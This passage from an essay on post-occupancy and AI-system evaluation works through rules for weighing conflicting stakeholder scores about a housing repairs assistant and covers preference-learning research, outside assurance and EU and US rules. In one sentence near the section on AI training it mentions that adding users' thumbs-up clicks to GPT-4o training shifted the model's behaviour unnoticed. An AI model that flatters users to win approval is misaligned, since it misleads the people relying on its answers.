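Before combining these scores, the evaluator should check whether the parties are relying on the same facts. The staff may think office tenants wait two days longer under version A, when the work orders show nine. Or the office tenants may blame the assistant for a shortage of plumbers. The evaluator can show everyone the same waiting times and ask them to rate both versions again. If the bystanders' score for A rises from -2.0 to -0.5 once they learn that waits were just as long the winter before, most of the conflict was about facts. If nobody's score moves, the parties' interests probably conflict, because a faster repair for one tenant means a slower one for another.

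It also helps to ask the parties, before they see the figures, what result would change their minds. A manager who would drop version A if office tenants waited more than a week is open to evidence. A tenant who thinks nobody should need a computer to get a boiler repaired will object however short the wait is, so the disagreement with her is about values.

The parties don't have to agree on every fact before anyone decides. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly argue that good discussion can correct voters' mistaken beliefs about what a policy will do, but that there is nothing wrong with letting people vote on differing beliefs that are all reasonably well informed. Suppose, then, that the table shows the scores that remain after everyone has seen the waiting times.

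### Adding up the scores

The simplest rule is a headcount average, which gives every person the same weight. The average is (20 × 2.5 + 1,000 × 2.0 - 200 × 2.0) ÷ 1,220, or 1.35, for version A and 0.92 for version B, so A ranks higher.

A headcount stops the people in charge from dominating the result. Even if all 20 staff had given version A the lowest possible score, it would still have averaged 1.26. But a large group with a little to gain can outvote a small one with a lot to lose. The result also depends on whom the evaluator counts. Version B would win if there were more than 412 bystanders, and an evaluator could exceed that number by counting everyone in the office tenants' households but only the person who typed the request from each user's household.

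Giving each party equal weight prevents large groups from outweighing small ones. Both versions then average 0.83, an exact tie. But each member of staff now counts 50 times as much as a user, which is hard to justify. The evaluator can also break the tie by redrawing the groups. If users under 40 and users over 40 count as separate parties, each with the scores users had before, version A wins by 1.13 to 0.88.

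Tripling the bystanders' weight favours version B, by 0.7 to -0.3. To find where the result changes, let *w* be the bystanders' share of the total weight, and let staff and users split the rest equally:

- **Version A:** 2.25 × (1 - *w*) - 2*w* = 2.25 - 4.25*w*
- **Version B:** 1 × (1 - *w*) + 0.5*w* = 1 - 0.5*w*

The two are equal when 1.25 = 3.75*w*, so the break-even weight is one third. Publishing that weight is more useful than publishing any of the averages, because people can then argue about whether the bystanders deserve more than a third of the weight instead of arguing about a total whose weights they never saw.

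### Weighting people by their stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would set the weights by giving each person power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. They think equal votes suit national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in the result. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little to lose overrule people with a lot to lose, which hardly treats them with equal respect. Strong feelings alone don't justify extra votes. Neither does expertise, because knowing how a system works doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests.

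They also prove that weighting votes by stake gives consistent results. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote counts in proportion to how much better it is, the option with the greater total benefit always wins. The proof still holds if the evaluator gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

Weighting by stake doesn't automatically help the bystanders. If the satisfaction scores measure stakes, version A is worth an extra 1.5 points to each of 20 staff and 1.0 to each of 1,000 users, a total of 1,030. Version B is worth an extra 2.5 points to each of 200 bystanders, a total of 500. Version A wins because this calculation always favours the same version as the headcount average.

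The result can change if reducing dissatisfaction matters more than increasing satisfaction. Under version B, each bystander gains two points below zero and half a point above it. If points below zero count *k* times as much as points above it, the bystanders' total becomes 200 × (2*k* + 0.5), which exceeds 1,030 when *k* is more than about 2.3.

Satisfaction is also a crude measure of stakes, because a tenant who has waited a month for heating can score no lower than -3, the same as one who has waited a week for a cupboard door. It would be better to record what was broken and for how long. Tenants' opinions would still be useful, because the association may know that a broken boiler matters most to families with babies without knowing whether they would prefer the earliest visit or one at a fixed time.

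Every party has a reason to exaggerate its stake. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby describe a rival scheme by Goodin and Tanasoca that might discourage this. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among all the decisions that affect them, so a tenant who uses many votes on repairs has fewer left for decisions about rent. This could work for a landlord that makes many decisions, but not for an evaluation of one assistant, where tenants have nothing else to use their votes on.

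When people can't represent themselves, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give those people's share of power to trustees likely to look after their interests. This might be the only way to include bystanders whom nobody can list, although the trustees would have to guess what the bystanders think.

### Floors and vetoes

A floor of zero for each party rules out version A, however much the users like it. The case for floors is that some losses are too serious for other people's convenience to outweigh, and that an average may not protect a small group. A floor is also easy to announce in advance.

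Applying a floor doesn't always require much evidence. Suppose the association has interviewed 25 bystanders, chosen at random, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 ÷ √25, or 0.3, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.62. The bystanders' true average for version A is therefore between about -2.6 and -1.4, so 25 interviews are enough to conclude that version A breaches the floor.

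The interviews are not enough to show that version B meets the floor. The range for B is roughly -0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero, and it would take about 40 interviews to exclude zero if the average stayed at 0.5. Version B therefore passes if the bystanders have to prove a breach, but neither version passes yet if the association has to prove that it meets the floor.

The margin of error also assumes the sample is random. If the 25 bystanders had come forward to complain, the other 175 would need to average only about 0.3 for the whole group's average to reach zero.

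Floors have several weaknesses:

- **They can hide individuals.** If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 37% of bystanders score version B below zero even though their average is above it.
- **They create a cliff edge.** A version that scores -0.1 with bystanders fails and one that scores 0.1 passes, although nobody would notice the difference.
- **They can block improvements.** If office tenants rated the old system -1.5, a new one that they rate -0.2 is better for them, but it still fails.
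- **They invite exaggeration.** A tenant who wants version A withdrawn has a reason to answer -3.

Basing the floor on a measured outcome, such as the number of days a home goes without heating, would make exaggeration harder. A sensible floor would also allow a version of the system that falls below it but is better for that party than any available alternative.

A veto is cruder than a floor because a party can use a veto for any reason, while a floor specifies which objections count. If every party could veto the version it liked less, the staff and users would block B, the bystanders would block A, and the association would keep its old phone line even if everyone preferred B to the phone line.

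### Putting the worst-off first

Another rule is to choose the version under which the worst-off party does best. That is version B, whose lowest score is 0.5, compared with -2.0 for A. The association could defend this choice to the bystanders by pointing out that they do worst under either version, but do better under B than under A.

However, the rule ignores how much everyone else loses. A third version that scored 0.6 with all three parties would beat version B, although 1,020 people would each lose 0.4 points so that 200 people could each gain 0.1. Counting points below zero more heavily, as in the calculation with *k*, favours the worst-off without ignoring everyone else's losses.

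The worst-off person may not belong to the worst-off party. Among the 1,000 satisfied users, there could be a dozen whose requests the assistant never understood and whose repairs nobody carried out. An evaluator who cares about the worst-off should look at the lowest individual scores within each party as well as the averages.

### Whether a 2 means the same to everyone

So far, a score of 2 from a receptionist has counted the same as a 2 from a tenant, which may be wrong. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, believed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. This seems too strong, since most people are confident that a month without heating is worse for one tenant than a squeaky door is for another. But comparing questionnaire answers is harder, and the different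 rules depend on different comparisons.

Suppose the office tenants score everything two points too low. Their true scores would be 0 for version A and 2.5 for version B. The gap between the versions is still 2.5 points, so the winner under any weighted average stays the same, but version A now just meets the floor.

Alternatively, suppose they put zero in the right place but give more extreme scores than everyone else, so that two of their points equal one of a user's. Their scores become -1.0 and 0.25. Version A still falls below the floor, but it now wins when each party has equal weight.

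| Rule | Winner | What the scores must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | A, by 1,020 to 200 | Nothing, because only the direction of each preference counts |
| Headcount average | A | A point is worth the same to everyone |
| Equal weight per party | Tie | A point is worth the same to every party |
| Triple weight for bystanders | B | A point is worth the same to every party |
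| Floor of zero | B | Zero means the same to every party |
| Worst-off party first | B | Each score means the same to every party |

The evaluator can test for these differences by asking all three parties to rate the same short description, such as a tenant who waits nine days for a new tap. If office tenants rate it much lower than staff do, either they rate more harshly in general or nine days without a tap is worse for someone who has lived through it. Asking them why they gave that rating should help the evaluator tell which explanation is right.

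### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An evaluator could avoid comparing scores by asking each party only to rank the versions. Arrow proved in 1951 that this has limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, when there are more than two options, no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
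2. It always produces a consistent ranking for the group, perhaps with ties.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
4. There is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose the association adds a version C. From best to worst, the staff rank the versions A, B, C; the users rank them C, A, B; and the bystanders rank them B, C, A. Two of the three parties prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever version the association picks, a majority would prefer another one.

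The theorem covers only methods that combine rankings of three or more options, so it doesn't show that every group judgement is arbitrary, though people sometimes read it that way. It doesn't apply to the original choice between A and B, and it doesn't rule out methods that use scores, which carry information that rankings leave out. A ranking shows that the office tenants prefer version B but not that they find version A intolerable.

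Comparing median scores is one method that Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out. The median of the three parties' scores is 2.0 for version A and 1.0 for version B, so A wins. A would still win if the bystanders had scored it -3, so evaluators can use a method that satisfies Arrow's conditions and still ignore the people worst affected.

Scores don't remove the comparability problem either. A result close to Arrow's still holds if people may have very different standards for awarding each grade. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid the impossibility unless the measurements are also comparable between people. This is a good reason for the association to spend money on finding out what the scores mean before it argues about which voting rule to use.

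### The 80% target for thermal comfort

Building standards have long combined occupants' verdicts on temperature by setting a target that at least 80% should find it acceptable. Karmann and colleagues calculated how many of their 351 office buildings would have met that target in the CBE survey, and the number depends on what counts as satisfied.

| Answers counted as satisfied | Buildings with at least 80% satisfied | Buildings with at least 60% satisfied |
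|---|---|---|
| Slightly satisfied or better | 2% | 11% |
| Neutral or better | 8% | 47% |
| Slightly dissatisfied or better | 33% in the summary, 22% in the detailed results | 83% |

The last definition comes from ASHRAE Standard 55, the main American comfort standard. The 2013 edition counted neutral answers and above as satisfied, and the 2017 edition added people who were slightly dissatisfied. Karmann and colleagues suggest that the aim may have been to turn a question about satisfaction into one about acceptability. The standard applies its 80% target to design and to how people feel at a given moment, not to long-term surveys, so the buildings that missed the target here did not violate the standard.

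The surveys ended in 2010, but dissatisfaction has probably not changed much since. In the larger CBE database described in *Lessons learned from 20 years of CBE’s occupant surveys*, 39% of people were dissatisfied with the temperature, compared with 43% in the older set.

A target that 98% of buildings miss is of little use for choosing between them, and it tempts people to redefine success. But an easy target can be worse if it pools everyone together. If everyone in the housing case agrees with their party's average, 1,020 of the 1,220 people, or 84%, are satisfied with version A. It then passes an 80% target even though every bystander is dissatisfied. To protect bystanders, the association would have to apply the target to each party separately.

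### Negotiation and the Design Quality Indicator

All of these rules are ways to choose from a fixed list of options, but people can add options by negotiating. Staff, users and office tenants might agree on a version D that holds back fewer visits than version B but lets the office book urgent repairs directly. If they score it 2.0, 1.7 and 0.3, its headcount average is 1.48, higher than that of either original version, and it meets the floor. The touring interviews that Gray and colleagues described also ended in negotiation between the groups, for much the same reason.

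The Design Quality Indicator (DQI), a British questionnaire for assessing buildings, supports this kind of discussion. It covers a building's functionality, build quality, and impact on people and its surroundings. Whyte, Gann and Salter, who helped to develop it, explain in *Indications of Design Quality* that it was originally meant to produce benchmarks. But the steering group agreed at its first meeting that no single result could be right for everyone, so respondents judge a building against what they want from it.

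The weights can make a large difference. Suppose a nurse and a town planner agree that a hospital scores 80% for functionality, 70% for build quality and 40% for impact. A nurse who weights these 60%, 30% and 10% would give the hospital 73% overall, while a planner who weights them 20%, 20% and 60% would give it 54%.

Whyte and colleagues argue that end users must be able to see the weights and challenge them. They think it is sound to compare the same people's judgements of different options, but are sceptical about comparing different groups' judgements of different options. The housing association is in a better position, because every party rated both versions. It can be fairly sure that bystanders prefer version B, but should be less sure that their 2.5 points are worth two and a half times a user's one point.

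The DQI also includes something like a minimum threshold. At the start of a project, participants mark each statement about the building as "required", "desired" or "inspired". "Required" means that meeting minimum standards is enough, and the other two call for something better. *The Role of the DQI in Managing Stakeholder Requirements in Construction Projects* (Kamara, 2013) describes a workshop for four new fire stations and a community centre. Participants marked 59 of the 99 statements as required, 29 as desired and 11 as inspired. The share marked as required was largest for build quality (76%) and smallest for impact (35%).

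The project team had marked all the statements before the workshop. The organisers had planned to revise the marks after the discussion, but found this unnecessary. Everyone may have agreed, or the residents may have found it hard to object, since only five of the 18 participants were local residents and most of the others worked for the fire service. One participant commented that "external stakeholders can find it difficult to engage in full process". Twelve of the 18 rated the tool very good or excellent, which suggests that they found the discussion worthwhile, but not that it led to better fire stations.

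The main objection to negotiation is that the parties have unequal power. The association's staff can refuse a version they dislike, while an office tenant would have to move house to escape it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make a similar point about employees, who can rarely leave a job without losing a lot, so their freedom to leave doesn't make up for having no say. Agreeing on minimum standards before the negotiation would give the weaker party some protection it doesn't have to bargain for.

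### Whose preferences an AI model learns

AI developers also combine conflicting verdicts, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In a common training method, people pick the better of two answers. The developer pools these choices, fits a single score to each answer, and trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the people comparing answers have different preferences, the scores learned from their comparisons put the answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting method. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another answer. Its rank therefore depends on how often people prefer it, not on how much it helps them.

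They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the developer pools everyone's comparisons, the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grants takes one point of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives 20 points to each of 20 poorer students. The average benefit rises by 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the grants out.

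The repairs assistant has the same problem. In a direct comparison, 84% of people would choose version A, and that figure would be the same even if the bystanders lost ten times as much. Pooling works well when disagreement is random noise that affects every answer equally. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to know how much people gain or lose has to ask them something other than which version they prefer.

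People can also manipulate a Borda count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four candidates, where a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. Two voters rank the candidates B, A, C, D, and the third ranks them A, B, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. But if the third voter dishonestly puts B last, A wins by 10 to 9. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers could similarly exaggerate to influence the model.

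Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that the developer can see where people disagree. They tested the method on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary scoring model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new method reduced this to 13% by penalizing answers whose scores varied widely, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without the penalty, it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, so somebody still had to decide how to handle the disagreement after the method had detected it.

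*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision explicit. It describes a system that helps to judge whether online comments are toxic, which people often disagree about. The system learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would rate a new comment. A moderator then designs a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for women. The system fills the seats many times with labellers who fit the design and combines their predicted ratings.

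When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as an existing dataset, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. This changed 14% of the system's classifications. The system also predicted those jurors' views more accurately than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

A jury's advantage is that anyone can see who has a seat. In the housing case, a jury with four staff, four users and four bystanders would reproduce the tie at 0.83, so whoever gave the bystanders a fifth seat would decide the result. But the jurors are predictions based on past answers, and the people they represent never hear about the case. An association that used a jury to represent its office tenants could get a confident verdict on version A without asking any of them. Gordon and colleagues present juries as a tool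 for well-intentioned people, and the moderators in their study allocated all the seats.

More recent work on AI still requires someone to choose how much weight to give each verdict. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up clicks to the training of GPT-4o in 2025, it in effect changed those weights, and did not recognise the result in time. CIRCLE allows extra weight for people who don't use AI, and that alone could reverse the verdict on the repairs assistant. In the simulated clinic of *Worse Together*, the researchers had to supply the rule that put urgent patients first, which settled the conflict at the expense of patients with routine appointments.

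### Reporting each party without a total

An evaluator could avoid choosing a rule by publishing the parties' scores side by side. Leaman and colleagues keep occupants' needs, environmental performance and value for money separate in this way. The table for the housing case shows that version A is bad for the bystanders, whereas GSA's average for its 22 buildings did not show the trouble in San Francisco. Sometimes no total is needed, because one version is better for every party.

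The argument for leaving out the total is stronger if no set of weights is neutral. Preiser asks evaluators to state whose values they are using, but that doesn't tell them whose to choose. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* argues that matching a measure to stakeholders' values can't make it politically legitimate. In the housing case, the stakeholders' values conflict, so any set of weights favours some stakeholders over others, which is one reason to take this argument seriously.

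But the association still has to pick a version. If the evaluator doesn't combine the scores, a manager will do it privately, and may give the most weight to the complaints they receive personally. The evaluator should therefore report the separate results first, then the break-even weight. This leaves the decision with the people responsible for it, but makes their assumptions harder to hide.

### A combined procedure

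The best parts of these rules can fit together in three steps:

1. **Each party decides what it knows best.** Office tenants report what the wait did to them, users report how much effort a request took, and the work orders show how long each repair took.
2. **Floors come first.** Before seeing any results, the association publishes a minimum for each party, and then rejects any version that falls below it.
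3. **Trade-offs follow in public.** The association compares the remaining versions, shows every party's result, and explains what weights its choice implies.

In the housing case, version A fails at the second step. Version B passes if further interviews confirm its score. Then there is nothing left to trade off, which will frustrate the 1,020 people who preferred A and give them a reason to negotiate something like version D.

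Choosing between B and D is much easier than choosing between A and B. D scores higher than B whether each person counts equally (1.48 to 0.92) or each party does (1.33 to 0.83). Bystanders slightly prefer B, but B would win only if they had more than 81% of the weight. Few people would defend that in public, whereas reasonable people could disagree about whether bystanders deserve more than a third. Someone who always puts the worst-off party first would still choose B, and should say so. The association would need many more than 25 interviews to be confident that D's score of 0.3 with bystanders is above zero.

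The result of this procedure depends mostly on the floor, and the three steps don't determine where to set it. With a floor of -2.5, version A would have passed and could have won on a headcount. Fixing the floor before anyone has seen the scores makes it harder to rig, but the association could still set it too low through ignorance, or so high that every version fails. If every version fails, the association should choose the one that comes closest to the floor and admit that it has missed its own standard.

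It also has to decide what the floor applies to. The San Francisco Federal Building would have passed a floor of zero for staff's overall satisfaction but failed the same floor for noise in its cubicles. GSA could have responded to that failure without closing the building, by trying higher partitions in a few areas, measuring how much of the cooling breeze they blocked, and letting the staff who sat there say whether the quiet was worth the heat.

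## Deciding who runs the evaluation and who must act on it

The housing association can apply a floor only if someone pays for the interviews and someone has the authority to withdraw version A when it fails. Most building projects have never given anyone either job, which is a large part of why post-occupancy evaluation is still uncommon, even though people have approved of it for half a century.

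### Why few buildings get an evaluation

Vischer (2001), in *Post-Occupancy Evaluation*, names four barriers to evaluating occupied buildings: cost, professional territory, time and skills. A study can be as cheap as the client likes, but it isn't included in the architect's fee, the builder's bid, the moving budget or the running costs, so somebody has to find new money for each building. Designers don't want outsiders to judge their work in a process they can't control. Tight schedules on new projects leave no time to go back to old ones. Because an evaluation can involve anything from accounting to acoustics, no profession regards it as its own job.

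Massachusetts dealt with the cost by making evaluation a funded stage of its public building projects. This worked well for police stations, where the state built a prototype, studied it in use and based later stations on the corrected design. On other projects, changes during construction often used up the evaluation money. The state also skipped studies of some early prisons because the results would have come too late to inform the next ones. So a budget helps only if nobody can spend it on something else and the results arrive in time to use.

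Fear of blame is harder to fix with money. Zimring and Rosenheck (2001), in *Post-Occupancy Evaluations and Organizational Learning*, describe a meeting at an organisation that had tried a new way of delivering buildings and left out a key review. A senior manager told the project manager, "We would have expected someone at your level to do better." Zimring and Rosenheck think everyone in the room learned to avoid both innovation and evaluation. Designers have another reason not to want a written list of faults, because it could help an owner who wants to sue. Occupants may also keep quiet. Schermer, in *Post-Occupancy Evaluation and Organizational Learning*, suggests that some fear looking disloyal or losing their office space.

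The people who could use a finished study may not know about it. Zimring and Rosenheck examined 18 evaluation programmes and found that project managers, consultants and clients were mostly unaware of past results, though the staff who wrote design standards knew more. The researchers found no case in which senior managers had used an evaluation to reconsider their goals. They cite an estimate that evaluators had completed more than 50,000 studies by 2001, yet guides that drew the results together were rare.

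### Studies that promote the client

Some organisations pay for evaluations because they expect to look good. In 2013, Leaman warned against "vanity studies", which are mainly about benchmarking and self-promotion. Every number in a vanity study can be true and still mislead, as GSA's 27% satisfaction figure did.

Leaman's talk also contains a simple defence against vanity studies. For each example, he listed in three short lines who had commissioned the study, whether the findings were public and whether anyone had followed it up. The first Elizabeth Fry study had joint public and private funding, published findings and a follow-up. The City of Melbourne commissioned the study of CH2, its own office building, and published some findings but not the energy or water figures. Leaman doesn't call this a vanity study, but readers can't judge a building with environmental ambitions without those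 figures, and his list alerts them to the omission.

### Remedies that building owners have tried

The most direct remedy is to make designers' pay depend on the result. When the drug company Ciba-Geigy built a $39 million laboratory in New York State, its architects and builders put their profits of $1.5 million at risk. About $500,000 of that depended on whether users found 14 features acceptable, with a pass mark of 70%. The designers consulted the scientists throughout and showed them full-size mock-ups. The building passed on everything except the fume hoods, which the team then modified.

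The sum was little more than 1% of the building's cost, so the incentive didn't have to be enormous. But the contract let the team substitute a physical measurement if users were dissatisfied with features such as soundproofing, so a meter reading could outweigh their complaints. The 70% pass mark also applied to all users together, so it could be met even if everyone in one room was unhappy.

Funders can require an evaluation or reward one. New York City's School Construction Authority made architects and engineers evaluate the schools they had designed, so that they had to hear from the people using them. This is an obvious conflict of interest. The authority reviewed each study before approving it and made some evaluators repeat interviews when it suspected bias. In Minnesota, the natural resources department attached an evaluation of two regional centres to its capital request for a third.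 The request was the department's first to be fully funded at the first attempt, and officials heard that the evaluation was a major reason.

Another remedy is to write aftercare into the contract. Under Soft Landings, a British approach that Leaman recommends, designers and builders stay involved after handover to help the occupants and adjust the building. They are therefore still under contract when complaints come in.

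Shared databases and design guides help keep findings from being forgotten. The US Postal Service had the same staff run its evaluations and maintain its design guidelines, so they could add what they learned to the guidelines. According to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies, the housing developer that studied Ohlone Gardens also uses its evaluations to inform its own design standards. Putting findings into standards seems more reliable than keeping a library of reports, because architects have to follow the standards even if they are too busy to read the reports.

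### Which obstacles recur with assistants

Evaluations of AI systems will probably lack a budget too. A hospital that buys an AI assistant pays for the software, the installation and perhaps some training, but it has no obvious reason to pay for phoning patients six months later. Time may be a bigger problem than in building, because developers update their models so often.

Responsibility is also easier to dodge. If the assistant sends patients to the wrong clinic, the hospital can blame the software firm that built the product, the firm can blame the developer of the underlying model, and the developer can blame the hospital's instructions. At least one of them stands to lose from an evaluation that might settle who is responsible.

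AI systems, though, are far easier to repair than buildings. GSA can't cheaply rebuild a tower, but a hospital can rewrite its assistant's instructions in an afternoon. A developer can also correct a fault for every operator at once, so a fix prompted by one hospital's findings could reach hundreds of others without anyone reading a report. A bad repair spreads just as quickly and widely, so it is more important to check the results later.

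### Developer, operator or outsider

No single organisation is well placed to do the whole evaluation.

| | Developer | Operator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | May see conversations, depending on the contract, but rarely what happened to the patient | Has the conversations and the appointment book | Sees only what the others hand over, unless a contract or law gives access |
| Independence | Wants to sell the model | Chose the assistant and may have to defend the choice | Strongest, but weaker if the operator pays and might hire it again |
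| Privacy | A technology company reads patients' messages | Already holds the patients' records | One more organisation sees private information |
| Power to force a change | Can change the model for everyone | Can change the instructions, reopen the phone line or cancel the contract | None, unless a contract or law provides it |

The hospital should pay for the evaluation, since it has promised patients a service. Its staff can extract the records, but an outsider should choose the sample, write the questions and analyse the answers. The outsider could work on the hospital's computers, with names removed from the records, and take away only totals. A rare illness and a date may still identify someone, so the outsider also needs a duty of confidentiality.

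Before anyone sees a result, the hospital should agree to a contract that lets the outsider publish without the hospital's approval and sets a deadline for the supplier to respond to faults. Otherwise, the outsider's independence would make little difference, because the hospital could suppress the report and the supplier could ignore it.

### A prototype for outside assurance

Kim and colleagues drew on financial auditing when designing their procedure for evaluating AI. They call the procedure "assurance" rather than "auditing" because it examines how people built and ran a system as well as what the system did, and aims to help those people improve it.

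The assessor first finds people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users, and members or representatives of the affected communities. The questions cover whether AI was a good idea to begin with, the data, the model, the testing, and how the system is monitored in use. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then uses a grid to rate each aspect of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", rating the process and the outcome separately.

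The lowest of the four overall grades is for inadequate access. This is clever, because an organisation can't avoid a bad grade by withholding its logs.

Kim and colleagues tested the procedure on the company's document-labelling tool by interviewing four employees who had worked on it. The company had abandoned the tool by then, and one employee said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". For the public agency's housing-assistance tool, which was still in testing, they interviewed seven people, including three staff who would use it. One of the three wanted concrete information about the tool's later effects but had no way to get it. The researchers also asked six experts for their opinion of the procedure.

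These findings are useful, but the study tested only part of the design. The researchers interviewed nobody who needed housing, although those people had the most at stake. One of the agency's staff doubted that people needing housing would understand the questions. The researchers also collected no data on outcomes, so they tested the interviews much more than the ratings of what each system achieved. They found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, which may have favoured people who already liked the idea.

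One expert thought the procedure was less suited to general-purpose AI, such as AI assistants. Others suggested changes for companies that build on another company's model, such as a separate role for the "integrator". That role would cover the software firm between the hospital and the developer, which has no clear place in most lists of parties.

Another expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to outside assurance. If that is typical, voluntary schemes will mostly attract organisations that expect a good grade, and their evaluations will again be vanity studies, though with better questionnaires. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the research. The firm would benefit if outside assurance caught on, though that doesn't make the idea wrong.

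### What EU law requires in December 2026

A law could compel the reluctant organisations. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and decisions about public benefits. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably count as high-risk. An assistant that books routine appointments probably would not, but one that decides which emergency patients to treat first would.

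Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the core high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one of the standards for high-risk systems by that update.

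Under the Act, a "deployer" is an operator, and a "provider" is whoever puts the system on the market. For a hospital's assistant, the provider may be the software firm rather than the model's developer.

| EU rule | Who must act | Effective date for listed high-risk uses | Who gets a say | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Provider | 2 December 2027 | Operators may supply data | Users and bystanders have no guaranteed part |
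| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | 2 December 2027 | The operator describes the groups affected | Those groups, unless the operator chooses to ask them |
| Notice that AI helps to make a decision (Article 26) | Operator | 2 December 2027 | Nobody, but the person concerned learns of the system | People whom the decision affects indirectly |
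| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Operator | 2 December 2027 | The person concerned can ask for reasons | People whom the decision affects indirectly |

The 2026 regulation did not expressly postpone Articles 72 and 86, and both formally began to apply in August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those it did postpone. In practice, the duties in both articles should therefore start when the postponed rules do.

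Article 72 is the Act's closest equivalent to a post-occupancy evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must actively collect and analyse data on their systems. Under *Chapter IX* of the Act, that data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. A provider could perhaps comply using only error rates and operators' reports, without ever speaking to a patient. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans. Adding a line to that template for results from users and bystanders would take very little effort.

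The impact assessment requires operators to think about the people affected, including how they could complain. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, suggests involving representatives of those people, so an operator can still write the whole assessment without consulting any of them. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right to an explanation also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. But the right doesn't help a patient who waits longer because an assistant gave someone else the slot, since that patient has received no decision to question.

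A high-risk system already in use before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. Assistants change often, so whether an older one must comply will depend largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it's obvious. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act, including a bystander, can also complain to the authorities. But they can complain only about a breach of the law, and a three-week wait may be legal.

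Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. If a system's makers didn't intend such images, the ban still applies when people can foreseeably produce them and the safeguards are inadequate. This protects bystanders directly, because consent must come from the person pictured, not the user. But for adults, the ban excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so it might still allow many of the Grok pictures of nearly undressed women.

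The EU's AI Office has strong powers over assistants whose developer makes both the model and the product, such as ChatGPT. It can demand access, inspect premises, appoint independent auditors, order changes and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions. The regulation does not require those auditors to interview users or bystanders. National authorities are responsible for most products that one company builds on another's model, which would usually include the hospital's.

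### What US federal guidance asks for

The US government's guidance names more of the parties but covers fewer organisations. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning AI that drives decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, which include consulting end users and the public and taking account of their feedback. They also include an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

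"The public" includes bystanders, so the memorandum comes closer than the EU rules to asking everyone. But agencies have a lot of freedom over how they consult, and an online comment form would mostly reach people who already know about the system. The memorandum also doesn't apply to private companies using AI for their own purposes. It could cover a federal veterans' hospital, but wouldn't cover a private hospital using the same assistant.

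### What a usable report contains

None of these rules requires everything a hospital would need to act on an evaluation, but a report that includes it all can still be short. It should open with Leaman's three facts: who commissioned it, whether all the findings are public and when someone will follow up. Each finding should then have its own entry, as in this invented example.

| Item | Entry |
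|---|---|
| Finding | Patients who book at the desk now wait 19 days on average, up from 12 before the assistant |
| Results by party | 82% of the assistant's users are satisfied with their wait, compared with 41% of desk patients |
| Response rate | 300 of 500 users (60%) and 240 of 400 desk patients (60%) |
| Model version | The version in use from 1 September to 30 November, with no updates in between |
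| Dissent | The outpatient manager blames a shortage of doctors |
| Repair | Reserve a quarter of early appointments for the desk |
| Person responsible | The head of bookings, by name |
| Check | 1 June, by the outside evaluator, with a target of 14 days |

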